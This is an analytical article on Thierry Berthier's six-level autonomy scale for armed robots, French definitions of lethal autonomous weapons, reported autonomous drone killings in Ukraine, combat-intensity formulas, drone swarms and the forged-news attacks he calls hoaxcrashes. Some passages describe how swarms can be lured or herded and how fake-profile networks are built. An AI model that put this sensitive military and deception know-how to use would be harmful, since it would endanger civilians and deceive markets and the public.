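# Thierry Berthier on military AI, autonomous weapons and AI security

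## Who Thierry Berthier is and how he grades armed robots by autonomy

Thierry Berthier is a French mathematician who writes, mostly in French, about cyberdefence, military robots and artificial intelligence. He lectures in mathematics at the University of Limoges and, according to *Thierry Berthier*, his author page on the French news site Atlantico, teaches in a computing department there. He also comments on technology for the general press. Atlantico lists 60 articles under his name, including one from July 2026 on a Chinese AI model.

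His other posts are harder to date because most of his institutional biographies are undated. In the University of Limoges interview *Cyber security*, he appears as a researcher with the cyberdefence chair at Saint-Cyr, the French army's officer academy, and as a member of a Limoges chair on the management of conflicts. He discusses the false announcement that sank the share price of the construction group Vinci in November 2016, so the interview took place after that. By July 2020 he was an associate researcher at CREC, the Saint-Cyr research centre, and he listed himself under that title on a paper in March 2022. Outside the university, he heads the security, AI and robotics group at Hub France IA, a French AI association, and is scientific director of Drones4Sec, the European professional federation for security drones, according to Polytechnique Insights' undated profile *Thierry Berthier*.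 Drones4Sec represents an industry that sells robots, which could influence Berthier's judgment of how useful robots are.

His work includes a book on digital traces and an article on defence AI that gave an early warning about autonomy. As he described it in the Limoges interview, the article argued that several autonomous systems, activated in sequence, could "get into resonance", become unstable without human supervision and perhaps start a conflict. In the same interview he called the French public's fear of AI irrational. His scale for armed robots reflects something of both attitudes, since he wants the machines on the battlefield with a person able to stop them.

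### SALA and SALIA

French officials use two acronyms for such machines. A SALA (*système d'armes létal autonome*) is a lethal autonomous weapons system, one that selects and engages targets without human intervention. A SALIA (*système d'armes létal intégrant de l'autonomie*) is a lethal weapon with some autonomous functions that stays under human command. France has renounced the use of SALA but has not ruled out SALIA. The defence ethics committee, which advises the armed forces ministry, endorsed this policy in its *Avis sur l'intégration de l'autonomie dans les systèmes d'armes létaux* (2021). It argued that a SALA would break the chain of command and give no assurance of respect for the laws of war.

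The definition of SALA therefore matters a great deal, and people define it very differently. In *Rapport d'information sur les systèmes d'armes létaux autonomes* (2020), the members of parliament de Ganay and Gouttefarde found that most campaigners against "killer robots" apply the term to any armed robot, even the remote-controlled drones that French forces flew in the Sahel. The big military powers, including France, reserve it for machines that work independently of any human. Berthier grades armed robots on a six-step scale of autonomy rather than simply classing them as SALA or not.

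### The six levels

He published the scale in May 2019, in issue 820 of the French defence journal *Revue Défense Nationale*. The article is titled *Systèmes armés semi-autonomes : que peut apporter l'autonomie ?* ("Semi-autonomous armed systems: what can autonomy bring?"). In *Le combat haute intensité*, the CREC paper of March 2022, Berthier writes that he proposed the scale in 2018, but his own footnote dates the article to May 2019. De Ganay and Gouttefarde give the same date, and the University of Namur's record for another article in issue 820, *Ethique et autonomie* (2019), has the same month. Berthier may well have drafted the scale in 2018.

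For each level of autonomy, Berthier describes what the human operator does and how the machine moves, detects objects, acquires targets and fires. For example, a tracked robot with a machine gun might be working near a farm where a figure behind a wall is holding something long that could be a rifle or a rake.

An **L0** robot is fully remote-controlled. An operator drives it from a console and, using pictures from its sensors, has to notice a figure, decide what it is and pull the trigger. The robot is easy to stop because it does only what the operator commands.

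**At L1, the robot copies its operator.** It follows a soldier towards the farm and reproduces the soldier's movements. Its sensors detect what the soldier has detected, and it aims from the sight of the soldier's weapon. It fires if and only if the soldier fires. The soldier alone still judges whether the figure is holding a rifle or a rake, but a mistake now brings more fire down on the figure.

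An **L2** robot is semi-autonomous in movement and detection. A supervisor supplies a route plan and indications of possible targets. The software works out the best path, detects the figure and suggests it as a target. The supervisor decides whether it is a target, and the robot shoots only after the supervisor authorises the shot.

**At L3, the robot is autonomous but needs permission to fire.** It finds its own way according to the terrain and its mission, recognises objects by itself and proposes the figure as a target. The supervisor's only remaining job is to approve or refuse the shot.

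**L4, autonomous under human oversight.** The robot moves, detects and selects a target, and opens fire on its own. A supervisor can switch it off or take back control. If the software mistakes a farmer's rake for a rifle, the supervisor has to notice in time to stop the robot from shooting the farmer.

At **L5 (autonomous without human oversight)**, the robot behaves as it does at L4, but nobody can take over or switch it off, so the only way to stop it is to destroy it.

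The decision to fire passes from a person to software between L3 and L4. Only the off switch changes from L4 to L5. Berthier's entries for movement, detection and target acquisition are the same at both levels.

The scale grades a robot's design, but the robot can behave differently in the field. An L4 robot that loses its radio link is in practice an L5 robot until the link returns. The permission required at L3 can also become a formality. De Roucy-Rochegonde (2026), in *L'Intelligence artificielle change-t-elle la nature de la guerre ?*, recalls the Israeli targeting programme Lavender, which left operators a few tens of seconds to approve each target. Lavender is not a robot, but an L3 supervisor under time pressure would be in much the same position.

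The scale is also difficult to apply because a single level has to cover several functions. A robot that navigates by itself but fires only when an operator pulls the trigger moves at L3 but fires at L0, so no single level fits it. French doctrine avoids this by grading each function separately, and Colonel Pierre Quéant of the air force staff urged the 2020 inquiry to do the same. The rapporteurs still found a graded scale of this kind more precise than the usual talk of a human "in", "on" or "out of" the loop.

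### Which levels Berthier thinks armies need

In the 2022 paper, Berthier dismisses L5 as the "Terminator" of the popular imagination and says it is of very little operational interest to armed forces. That leaves L0 to L4 as the useful levels, though they are not equally mature. He cites the Russian Marker platform as an L1 system that has existed since 2018, and thinks L2 and L3 systems could serve on land, in the air, at sea and underwater. For L4 he gives only one application, an anti-submarine operation in wartime. He also uses the levels to break down his measure of combat intensity.

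Berthier says little about the anti-submarine case beyond remarking that underwater missions such as long intelligence patrols need a high degree of autonomy. It could be defended on the grounds that there are few civilians under the sea, and that radio barely penetrates seawater, so a supervisor on shore cannot approve each shot. But a robot too deep to receive approval could not receive an order to stop either. Unless it had an acoustic link or came up regularly for orders, Berthier's one example of a useful L4 weapon would spend much of its patrol working at L5, the level he dismisses.

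Berthier gave evidence to the 2020 inquiry by video, and the annex to its report lists him as an associate researcher at CREC. De Ganay and Gouttefarde print his whole grid. They also relay his assessment that practically all military powers, and even some non-state groups, had a good command of L0 to L2 at the time, while the higher levels existed as research demonstrators such as the American ship Sea Hunter.

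The rapporteurs agreed with Berthier on full autonomy, seeing no operational interest in it because a weapon has to fit into a chain of command. Their agreement supports his view less than it seems to, because they took the scale from him. Gérard de Boisboissel, who matched its levels to the official vocabulary for them, was also Berthier's colleague at Saint-Cyr and had written a 2019 conference paper with him on autonomous systems in infantry units. But the inquiry held some thirty hearings, several with serving officers, so Berthier was far from its only source on what armies want.

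### Is an L4 robot a SALA?

A robot that shoots a figure behind a wall while a supervisor watches, ready to switch it off, is hard to classify under every French definition of autonomous weapons.

De Ganay and Gouttefarde define SALA as weapons able to choose and engage a target alone, without human intervention, in a changing environment. An L4 robot can do this, so on the plain wording it is a SALA. Yet the two rapporteurs also write that there is hardly any doubt that only L5 corresponds to SALA, and Boisboissel classes L2, L3 and L4 together as "semi-autonomous" lethal weapons. The rapporteurs' definition is consistent with their claim about L5 only if "without human intervention" means "without any possibility of human intervention", a much narrower reading that they do not argue for. Bastien Lachaud, a left-wing member of the inquiry, warned in an annex that a narrow definition must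 not lead people to neglect grave misuses of these technologies that fall outside it.

France's diplomatic position is more favorable to L4 robots. In August 2019, France reserved the term SALA for systems that can both define or alter the framework of their mission without human validation and use lethal force without any human control or supervision. It did so in the Geneva talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the UN treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. An L4 robot is not a SALA under this definition because it has a supervisor.

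In its 2021 opinion, the ethics committee uses yet another criterion. It defines a SALA as a weapon programmed so that it can change its own operating rules, particularly those on engaging targets, beyond the framework set for it, and can then compute a decision to act without a commander's assessment of the situation. With a SALIA, a commander who has assessed the situation may delegate even the engagement of targets, for a limited time and area and under conditions. The system must also have safeguards that keep the commander from giving up the duties of assessing the situation and reporting on it.

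Under these definitions, an L4 robot can be either a SALIA or a SALA. If an officer studies the ground around the farm, then sends the robot in for two hours with fixed rules about what it may attack, the robot is a SALIA, provided the safeguards are there, even though it fires by itself. If the same robot has software that can widen its list of targets beyond the officer's instructions, it is a SALA, with or without an off switch. The committee recommends emergency shutdown only where appropriate ("si c'est opportun"), though it reserves the power to cancel a mission to the chain of command, which would be hard to exercise without some kind of switch. Still, the off switch, which separates L4 from L5 on Berthier's scale, does not determine whether the committee counts a robot as a SALIA or a SALA.

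The committee's test is probably better ethically, because it concerns what a commander knew and allowed, but it is harder to apply. An inspector can check whether a robot has a working shutdown command much more easily than whether its software could ever exceed its framework. The SALA category may also be empty, in which case a state would give up almost nothing by renouncing it. The committee notes that some experts consider self-modifying programming a contradiction in terms, since a human must have programmed the ability to modify.

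### The killings reported in Ukraine

On 10 June 2026, *New Scientist* reported that fully autonomous drones had killed Russian soldiers in a test two years earlier. Its source was Alexander Kokhanovskyy, head of the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center. According to Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), ten quadcopters flew towards the front near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they encountered. AVbrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* quotes Kokhanovskyy as saying that after launch "there is no connection to the drone at all". There was no video feed either.

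If that description is accurate, the drones were L5, because people chose the area and the time, and after that nobody could approve a target, take over or call the drones back.

The deaths are less certain than the design. According to InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* (2026), piloted drones later inspected the area and found "a couple" of dead Russian soldiers, and the operators concluded that the autonomous drones had killed them. Nobody watched them die, the account comes from a manufacturer, and soldiers near Bakhmut could have been killed in many other ways.

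The quadcopters were plainly SALA under the 2020 French wording. Under the French ethics committee's wording they probably were not, because their one rule, to attack whatever was there, never changed. They also don't seem to be SALIA, because drones with no link cannot report to a commander.

A more recent and less clear case occurred on 6 July 2026, when a small winged Russian drone heading for a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia hit a wall and the debris killed three civilians. After examining this wreck and others, Ukrainian investigators believe they can prove that Russia lets AI choose the final target, according to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), which relays a *New York Times* report. Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, adds that the drone carried an Nvidia minicomputer that is not sold in Russia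 but is available through resale markets. A drone whose software chooses and attacks a target is at least L4. This one was L5 only if its operators had no way to call it off, which cannot be determined from who chose the target.

Berthier allowed L5 some operational interest, though "very little", and what happened after the Ukrainian test partly supports him. Kokhanovskyy's company has not repeated the test, and a Ukrainian commander said that his pilots use only semi-autonomous systems in which people make the key decisions. A weapon that attacks everything in an area is useful only where there are no friendly troops or civilians, and a commander can rarely be sure of that.

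Berthier's dismissal of L5 looks too quick for small disposable drones. The Terminator comparison obscures them, but L5 as he defines it includes them as well as humanoid killing machines. He warns in his own paper that an enemy can attack a remote-controlled drone through the link to its pilot. A drone without a link avoids this weakness, but nobody can stop it. That trade-off is poor for a large, expensive robot that an army wants back, but it may look quite attractive for a cheap quadcopter on a jammed stretch of front.

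### The French debate in June 2026

On 17 June 2026, one week after the *New Scientist* report, the National Assembly's European affairs committee adopted a resolution supporting a binding treaty. The accompanying report, Pribetich (2026), *Rapport sur la proposition de résolution européenne (n° 2748)*, still described whether fully autonomous systems were operational as a matter of debate.

The resolution uses the Geneva expert group's definition of a lethal autonomous weapon (SALA), which is a system that can select and engage a target without intervention by a human user in the execution of those tasks. An L4 robot meets that definition. The committee then added that the definition does not cover SALIA, meaning systems with autonomous functions under human control, which appears to exempt L4 robots. But Pribetich's explanation of the French approach is stricter. It accepts SALIA when the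 final decision to engage remains with a human, which is not the case at L4. L3 robots are acceptable on either reading, but the status of L4 robots depends on which one is used.

Pribetich, who tabled the resolution, thinks the boundary between SALA and SALIA is too formal and easy to get around. States could build weapons that fall just below the legal threshold, then quickly raise their autonomy once a war began. An L3 robot on Berthier's scale already finds and selects its own targets, so raising its autonomy might take little more than a software change to remove the request for permission. Pribetich would rather ask whether human control is real and whether the person exercising it can be identified.

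The adopted text invites France and the other parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons to promote the opening of negotiations, based on a draft of 12 May 2025, at their conference in November 2026. It also calls for a conference of like-minded states and a public clarification of the French position on autonomy in lethal weapons. The French army has a practical reason to want that clarification too. De Roucy-Rochegonde reports that the army's Pendragon project is due to field a first robotic combat unit in summer 2027, with about fifteen ground robots and sixty aerial drones that can carry out missions fully autonomously.

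## How he measures combat and analyses drone swarms

Berthier has a second tool, combat intensity, for estimating how much fighting a unit such as Pendragon would do, which grading each of its robots doesn't show. It measures how much weighted military activity takes place in a given space and time. He presented it in 2021, in the slides *Combat de haute intensité, unités robotisées et cybersécurité*, and again in the CREC paper of March 2022. He found the phrase "high-intensity combat" ambiguous and wanted to replace it with a formula. *La haute intensité* (2022), an article on the French strategy site Le Rubicon, similarly argues that nobody has clearly delimited low, medium and high intensity, and that real conflicts vary by infinitely many degrees.

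### Building the measure

Berthier starts with a cube of space, with side *a* and volume *V* = *a*³, and a period of time *T*. He then lists everything that happens in the cube during that period and counts each kind of action. The first number, a₁, might be the number of 5.56 mm rounds fired, a₂ the 12.7 mm rounds, a₃ the RPG-7 warheads and a₄ the mortar shells. Later entries cover aerial drones, then electronic, cyber, intelligence and psychological operations. Together the numbers form an activity vector, A = (a₁, a₂, …, a_N), and N is large because the list has to be exhaustive.

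A mortar shell does more damage than a rifle round, so a power vector, P = (p₁, p₂, …, p_N), gives each kind of action a weight. The combat "energy" is the weighted sum:

E = p₁a₁ + p₂a₂ + … + p_N a_N

Suppose a rifle round has a weight of 1, a mortar shell 200 and an attack drone 500. A unit that fires 3,000 rounds and 20 shells and launches 4 drones produces 3,000 + 4,000 + 2,000 = 9,000 units of energy. These units are defined only by the chosen weights and are unrelated to joules.

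Intensity is energy divided by space and by duration. Berthier gives one version by volume and another by surface, where *S* is the area of the cube's projection onto a flat surface:

I = E / (V × T)

J = E / (S × T)

The surface version leaves out a lot of empty air. Berthier also offers a non-linear version of the energy, E = ⟨F(A), Q⟩, in which an operator F transforms the activities before a new set of weights, Q, is applied. In the simple sum, a jammer adds the same energy whether there are a hundred drones in the air or none. Berthier does not specify F, but it could make the jammer count for more when there are drones to jam.

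His formula for intensity at a single instant seems to contain a mistake. He reasonably lets activity and weights vary with time, but he still divides by the battle's whole duration, *T*. If the activities are rates of fire, the same minute of shooting counts as half as intense in a two-day battle as in a one-day battle. Dividing by space alone would fix this.

### Gergovia and Borghetto

Berthier thinks his formulas could estimate the intensity of two historical battles, but he does not calculate it for either. At Gergovia, in 52 BC, Caesar's 36,000 men fought more than 50,000 Gauls for less than a day, within a square measuring 5 km on each side. At Borghetto, on 30 May 1796, Bonaparte's 28,000 men fought 18,000 Austrians, and Berthier proposes using a square measuring 40 km on each side and a period of 24 hours.

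The number of soldiers can serve as a rough proxy for energy, with each soldier given a weight of one and each battle lasting a day.

| Battle and side of the square | Soldiers | Soldiers per km² | Soldiers per km³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gergovia, 5 km | 86,000 | 3,440 | 688 |
| Borghetto, 40 km | 46,000 | 29 | 0.7 |
| Borghetto, 5 km | 46,000 | 1,840 | 368 |

With the squares Berthier uses, Gergovia is about 120 times as intense as Borghetto by surface and about 960 times by volume. With equal squares, the factor falls to 1.9, the ratio of the two armies' sizes, so nearly all of the difference comes from his choice of area. That choice is odd because he describes the fighting at Borghetto as confined to a small zone near one village, but his square for that battle covers 1,600 km².

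The weights can also reverse the result. If each soldier at Borghetto counted double because of the muskets and cannon, the battle would score 3,680 on the smaller square, higher than Gergovia. Berthier gives no method for setting weights. He cites his 2019 conference paper with de Boisboissel on the "power multiplier" of autonomous systems, but takes no values from it. He also doesn't specify the score above which combat becomes "high intensity".

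So the formula can rank battles only once people have agreed on the space, the period and the weights. A rule for drawing the cube, such as using the smallest one that contains nine-tenths of the activity, would remove some of the arbitrariness. Berthier wants to run simulations at different intensities to check French doctrine and compare swarming algorithms. The problem is smaller there, because a modeller can keep the cube and the weights the same from one run to the next.

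### Intensity by type of weapon

The wars in Syria, in Yemen and between Armenia and Azerbaijan persuaded Berthier to also measure each technology separately. He splits the energy into parts for artillery, ground robots, aerial drones, naval robots, electronic warfare, cyber operations and intelligence. Dividing each part by space and duration gives a categorical intensity. In the example above, drones contribute 2,000 of the 9,000 units, or 22%. He also splits the energy by level of autonomy, from L0 to L5.

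This works for the simple sum. In the non-linear version, some of the energy can come from drones and jammers acting on each other, and Berthier has no rule for dividing that energy between the two categories.

Categorical intensity is probably the most useful part of his scheme, because drones now do so much of the fighting. Tourret (2025), in a study for the French think tank Ifri, attributes 60 to 70% of all losses in Ukraine in 2025 to drone strikes. In the Nagorno-Karabakh war, the most drone-heavy conflict before 2022, drones accounted for about 45% of the armour, vehicles, artillery and air-defence batteries lost. The two figures cover different kinds of losses, and both measure damage, whereas Berthier's formula measures activity.

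Perrot (2026), writing for the French cybersecurity forum CyberCercle, cites a Ukrainian defence ministry count of 22,000 missions by autonomous ground robots in three months, or about 240 a day, and warns that reliable numbers are hard to find. To turn that count into a measure of combat intensity, an analyst would still have to decide which stretch of front to include and how much weight to give a supply run relative to an attack.

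### How a swarm flies without a controller

In a swarm, robots coordinate by local rules without a central controller. Berthier takes his explanation from Craig Reynolds, a computer scientist who in 1986 reproduced the flight of a flock with three rules for each member:

1. **Separation:** keep a minimum distance from the nearest neighbours.
2. **Alignment:** head in the neighbours' average direction, at their speed.
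3. **Cohesion:** move towards the neighbours' average position.

If a drone on the left edge of a swarm swerves right to avoid a mast, nearby drones turn slightly to match the new average heading around them, and their own neighbours then do the same. The turn spreads through the whole swarm, including drones that never detected the mast. Each drone needs to track only a few others, so the method can work for very large swarms.

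Drone light shows look like swarms, but a computer on the ground tracks every drone and commands its path, much as air traffic control does, and the drones make no decisions. People often confuse the two. Kallenborn (2020), in *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?*, defines a swarm by the drones' ability to change their behaviour as they communicate, then gives the thousand-drone display at the 2018 Olympics as an example. Yet such shows are entirely pre-programmed, according to *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, a 2026 commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI.

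Berthier himself blurs this distinction slightly. Earlier in the same paper, he describes a person controlling a swarm through one or more leader robots that the rest copy. This makes the group easier to command, but it also makes the leaders priority targets for the enemy.

For military use, designers add rules that spread the drones over an area and keep them from all attacking the same target. The drones can also have different roles, such as sensor, attacker, decoy or radio relay. In one case Berthier describes, unarmed drones scout the ground and signal to armed ones how best to strike.

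### The 2018 study

Berthier says swarming makes drones much more effective than central supervision does. He cites a 2018 US Army study which, he reports, found that semi-autonomous swarming raised lethality by at least 50% and halved losses.

The study is Williams (2018), *Swarm Weapons*, a monograph by a US Air Force major who was a student at an Army college. It carries a notice that the opinions are the student's own. Williams wrote a computer simulation in which drones had 120 minutes to find and destroy 200 targets scattered over 1,590 square miles, among 50 threats. Each drone had a one-in-four chance of destroying its target. In the simulation, 800 swarming drones destroyed 55% of the targets, compared with 47% for 1,000 drones that did not swarm.

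That is 94 targets against 110. Per drone, the swarm did about 46% better, slightly under Berthier's "at least 50%". His figure for losses is much further off. When Williams used the drones only for reconnaissance, the swarm's survival rate was 9% higher and it lost 220 aircraft. The loss rate fell by between 18 and 29%, depending on whether "9% higher" means 9% or nine percentage points and whether 800 or 1,000 drones took off.

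A more serious problem is that Williams did not test Berthier's claim. The drones in the comparison group did not communicate, and no central computer coordinated them. The simulation suggests that coordinated drones beat uncoordinated ones, but it is not evidence that a swarm beats a well-run central controller.

### Super swarms

Berthier also wrote in 2022 that attacks by tens of thousands of small aerial and naval drones would be technically feasible in 2025, according to recent studies by DARPA, the American defence research agency. He added that the officials running DARPA's "Super Swarm" programme want such swarms classed as weapons of mass destruction.

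For this he cites a *Forbes* article of June 2020. The article's opening, reproduced in AviationPros' *U.S. Army's New Drone Swarm May Be a Weapon of Mass Destruction*, shows that the idea came from Kallenborn, an outside consultant. Kallenborn wrote the study for a US Air Force research centre and stated that the views were personal. In the 2021 slides, Berthier had attributed the super swarm programme to the US Navy and given the swarms' size as 10,000 to 50,000 machines.

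The misattribution matters because Kallenborn's claim is narrower. He applies the label only to armed, fully autonomous swarms, arguing that they could kill many people and could not adequately tell civilians from soldiers. Berthier's main scenario is an attack on an aircraft carrier by 10,000 drones in the air, on the surface and underwater. These drones are only semi-autonomous, and there are few civilians on or around a carrier at sea. Kallenborn also thinks drone swarms would make a poor strategic deterrent, because there are many ways to defend against them.

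### Does speed force autonomy?

Berthier argues that an attack on this scale would happen too fast for people to keep up. Attackers and defenders would try to exploit and outwit each other's algorithms in real time, above and below the water. The search for a defence speeds up the race towards robots and autonomy.

Simple arithmetic supports Berthier on defence. If an operator needs five seconds to examine a target and approve a shot, clearing 10,000 targets takes one operator nearly 14 hours and a hundred operators more than eight minutes. An L3 defence, which needs permission for each shot, would fail. An L4 defence could work, because an officer decides in advance where and when the system may fire. The officer can also switch the system off, and the need for speed is no reason to remove that ability.

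The argument is weaker for the attacker, who usually chooses when to strike. In Williams's design, a person approved every target before the swarm struck. Destroying 110 targets in 120 minutes requires about one approval every 65 seconds, which a person can manage.

Dominique Lambert, in *Armes autonomes et combats à haute intensité*, a companion CREC paper, accepts that speed and numbers push armies towards autonomy. But he worries that when two masses of autonomous weapons meet, their reactions can feed on each other, so that a small disturbance grows until neither side controls its weapons. Berthier once gave a similar warning about systems that "get into resonance", but he doesn't discuss it in his account of super swarms. Lambert wants legal reviews of new weapons and an international detection system, perhaps modelled on the one that monitors nuclear tests. Detection would be difficult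 because new swarm software produces no seismic signal, as a nuclear explosion does.

### Turning a swarm's rules against it

Robots also give an enemy more to attack. An enemy can attack a drone's link to its pilot, deceive its sensors, or take it over and send it back against its owner. Image-recognition software can misread what a camera shows. A drone can carry out a cyberattack as well as suffer one. Berthier devotes half of his 2021 slides to such risks for light drones.

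Another weakness of a swarm is that its members follow rules an enemy may be able to work out. Drones that always avoid collisions will give way to intruders, so a few outside drones could herd the group somewhere else. Drones that all prefer the most valuable target may all go for a decoy. A defender facing an unknown swarm would watch how it moves and reacts to intruders, and try to infer the rules. In Williams's simulation, a careful arrangement of threats and targets similarly lured the swarm into a trap. He compares this to dolphins circling a school of fish until the fish pack themselves into a ball.

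Berthier warns that one targeting error can cascade through a swarm. Suppose ten drones each have a 10% chance of mistaking a bus for a military truck. If they classify the bus independently, all ten will be wrong about once in ten billion times. If the other nine rely on the first drone's report, all ten will be wrong one time in ten, even though the average number of errors is the same.

Williams's remedy is to have a person check each target, but Berthier argues that fast combat leaves no time for this. Berthier does not resolve the conflict. It is most serious in a defence against thousands of drones, because the defenders would have to rely on their software just when the enemy was trying hardest to fool it.

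Drones that do not communicate with each other avoid some of this. Kallenborn points out that a mere mass of drones is immune to attacks on communication within the group, though an enemy can still cut its links to the operators. The rules may not stay secret for long either. In a July 2026 report, the French Sénat put the average time between a new drone technology and the enemy's response at only six weeks.

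### Swarms in 2025 and 2026

Berthier forecast what would be feasible, so the absence of a 10,000-drone attack does not prove him wrong, but actual use has been far smaller. According to RUSI's commentary, nobody has used swarms on any meaningful scale on Ukraine's battlefields. It describes current practice as one operator directing many machines, a number that can now reach 100. Ukraine used 117 partially autonomous drones in Operation Spiderweb, its 2025 strike on Russian strategic bombers. A 10,000-drone attack would use about 85 times as many.

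*Drone Swarms Go to War*, by contrast, calls swarms a "battlefield staple" in Ukraine. It describes small groups of drones that use software from the American company Swarmer to decide among themselves which attacks first and when. *Stronger together* describes a January 2026 video from the US Department of War that shows several drones hitting targets in quick succession. The operator only selects a target, and if one drone is lost, another takes over its target. These groups coordinate as Berthier's definition requires, so the disagreement with RUSI is mostly about scale.

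Ukraine and Russia build and lose millions of drones a year, but, as Polytechnique Insights cautions, these are yearly totals, not the number of drones in the air together. RUSI's commentary cites evidence that Russian salvos of hundreds of drones, launched without good planning software, are less efficient than smaller ones. That supports Berthier's view that coordination gives a group of drones much of its power. His date for super swarms looks early, though. A French army research note of July 2021, Guendouz (2021), *Essaims de drones*, uses 2035 as its horizon for studying swarms in high-intensity combat.

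### Cheap robots in other hands

In December 2023, Berthier and de Boisboissel published an article on cheap robots in the *Revue Défense Nationale*. Its title includes the phrase "metrics of dissemination", but the abstract, listed in Grafiati's *Literatura académica sobre el tema "Capacités robotiques"*, contains no figures. They write that anyone can easily obtain capable machines and use them for terrorism or crime, and that countries urgently need new counter-drone defences. In his 2021 slides, by contrast, Berthier's example of a cheap and effective drone was a military aircraft, the Turkish Bayraktar TB2, which carries four laser-guided missiles.

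Events since then have largely proved him right. The Académie de l'air et de l'espace (2026) writes that the spread of consumer drones and their malicious use justified counter-drone measures, particularly at the Olympic Games. In November 2025, the chairman of the National Assembly's defence committee opened a hearing with the general in charge of French air defence by recalling that drones of unknown origin had recently disrupted civil airports in several European countries (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 17*, 2025).

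Kallenborn expects criminal and terrorist groups with cheap drones to manage many at once long before they can make them cooperate as a swarm, because communication between the drones is the hard part. Free software may be narrowing that gap. Righetti and Boulanin (2025) warn in *Is Open Robotics Innovation a Threat to International Peace and Security?* that open robotics research lowers the barriers for non-state actors as well as states, and Operation Spiderweb depended on open-source software.

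## False data, online manipulation and attacks on AI systems

A decoy that lures a swarm off its target is false data, a subject Berthier wrote a book about before his papers on combat. *Des traces numériques aux projections algorithmiques* ("From digital traces to algorithmic projections"), published in 2018, starts with the records people leave on computers and moves on to fake profiles, forged press releases and espionage.

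### From traces to projections

Berthier defines a digital trace as a set of binary words (finite strings of 0s and 1s) forming a file that a computer system creates and stores after a person interacts with it, willingly or not. The trace includes the program's output and anything else the system keeps, such as logs. A blog post is a voluntary trace, and the IP address that a website records is an involuntary one. A person's traces together make up their digital identity. Berthier writes that three records from phone masts are enough to identify a phone's user with more than 95% certainty.

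Three phone mast records may well single out one phone among millions, but linking that phone to a name requires another file, such as a list of subscribers. The trace does not show who produced it, on which machine, with which program, or whether they meant to. Berthier concludes that the idea of a trace is adequate for loosely describing someone's digital identity but too weak for classifying data or finding its source.

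He replaces it with the algorithmic projection, which keeps the person, the system and the algorithm attached to the data. Let P(x, S, A, t) stand for the data that person x leaves on system S through algorithm A at time t. Berthier then builds upwards:

- The **elementary projection** is P(x, S, A, t) itself.
- The **S-projection**, P_S(x), is the union of P(x, S, A, t) over every algorithm and time, so it holds everything x has left on one system.
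- The **global projection**, P(x), is the union of P_S(x) over every system.

Suppose Claire has a toll badge in her car and an email account at her office, and three records exist for one morning.

| Time | System | Algorithm | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8:40 | Toll network | Badge payment | Claire's badge, gate A |
| 8:50 | Office mail | Send | Message from Claire's desktop computer |
| 9:25 | Toll network | Badge payment | Claire's badge, gate B |

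Her projection on the toll network contains the two gate records, and her projection on the mail system contains the message. Her global projection for the morning consists of all three.

The records appear to contradict each other because Claire's badge was on the motorway when the message left her desktop. A colleague may have used her account, or someone may have borrowed her car. She may also have written the message the night before and scheduled an algorithm to send it. An investigator with many unlabelled files could easily miss the contradiction.

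The investigator can't use the formalism to determine which explanation is right. Berthier writes that a projection assigns a trace its origin "de manière déclarative" (by declaration). Someone must declare that Claire sent the message before it can enter her projection, and the declaration may be false. Proof has to come from elsewhere, such as a camera at the toll gate. Even a cryptographic signature shows only that the sender had Claire's key.

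A well-kept system log already has columns for user, machine, program and time, so much of this is standard record-keeping written in set notation. The union across systems is probably more useful, since Claire's contradiction appears only when someone compares the toll network's records with the mail server's. That comparison isn't always possible because, as Berthier notes, a platform may have disappeared by the time anyone examines the data it generated.

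### Impersonation and invented people

False data fits the same description, except that the declared person is not the real one. The book distinguishes three kinds of impersonation. An impostor can log in with a real user's credentials, imitate the user on the same system without logging in as that user, or pose as the user from a different system. The use of stolen credentials is especially hard to spot because the system and the algorithm are genuine. An invented profile has no real person behind it, and the impostor has to make up an entire projection.

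A coherent set of such inventions is what Berthier calls a fictitious data architecture. He writes that sophisticated cyberattacks often begin with one.

He also devotes a section to how complex it is to keep a group of fake profiles consistent. A single fake engineer needs only a career and a photograph that don't contradict each other, but five fake colleagues must also be consistent with one another, which makes 10 pairs to check. Fifty profiles make 1,225 pairs, and *n* profiles make *n*(*n* − 1)/2. Each new post must also be consistent with the other profiles. These counts overstate the work somewhat, since most people in a large network needn't know each other, though a suspicious target needs to find only one contradiction.

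Language models have probably made false data easier to produce. Operators of Lazarus, an attack group with reputed links to North Korea, reportedly used generative AI in 2024 and 2025 to create fake companies and employees on social networks, according to the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI's threat report *L'IA générative face aux attaques informatiques* (2026).

### The 136-billion-dollar tweet

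On 23 April 2013 the Twitter account of the Associated Press falsely reported that there had been two explosions in the White House and that Barack Obama was injured. In six minutes the tweet reached two million followers and the main American share indexes fell by 1%, erasing $136 billion, according to Oliver Williams's *Markets and the perils of Twitter* (2013). Al Arabiya's *Pro-Assad hackers infiltrate The Associated Press, cause chaos* (2013) gives $136.5 billion and relays the attribution of the hack to the Syrian Electronic Army, a group of hackers who supported the Assad regime. In January 2015 the group also briefly took over the Twitter account of *Le Monde*, according to *Syrian group hacks French newspaper's Twitter account* (2015).

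Berthier uses the tweet as an example in his chapter on the value of data, under the heading "a tweet worth 136 billion dollars". The figure is sound as a measure of the market's fall. If $136 billion was 1% of the market, the whole market was worth about $13.6 trillion.

The headline figure is far too high as a measure of damage, because the loss was brief. An investor who sold a million dollars' worth of shares at the bottom lost about $10,000, and the buyer gained about the same when the price recovered. Investors who did not trade lost nothing. The actual harm depends on how many shares were traded during those minutes, which the headline figure leaves out.

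### The Vinci hoaxcrash

Berthier calls this kind of attack a *hoaxcrash*. *ALETHEION*, a set of slides for a cybersecurity venture of the same name, defines it as using impersonation to spread false financial news about a listed company and make its share price collapse. The attacker then speculates on the share while the price is unstable. The slides list six cases between 2013 and 2016, but several fit the definition badly. The White House tweet was not about a company, and Berthier gives purely political motives for three cases, including an environmental campaign against the mining company Whitehaven Coal.

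The attack on the construction group Vinci is a much better fit. At 16:05 on 22 November 2016, newsrooms received a forged press release in Vinci's name about accounting irregularities, a revision of its accounts and the dismissal of its finance director. The forgers set up a false website and email addresses containing the company's name, and used the names of its communications director and head of press. According to Vinci (2016), they had not broken into its computers, so in Berthier's scheme this was impersonation from another system.

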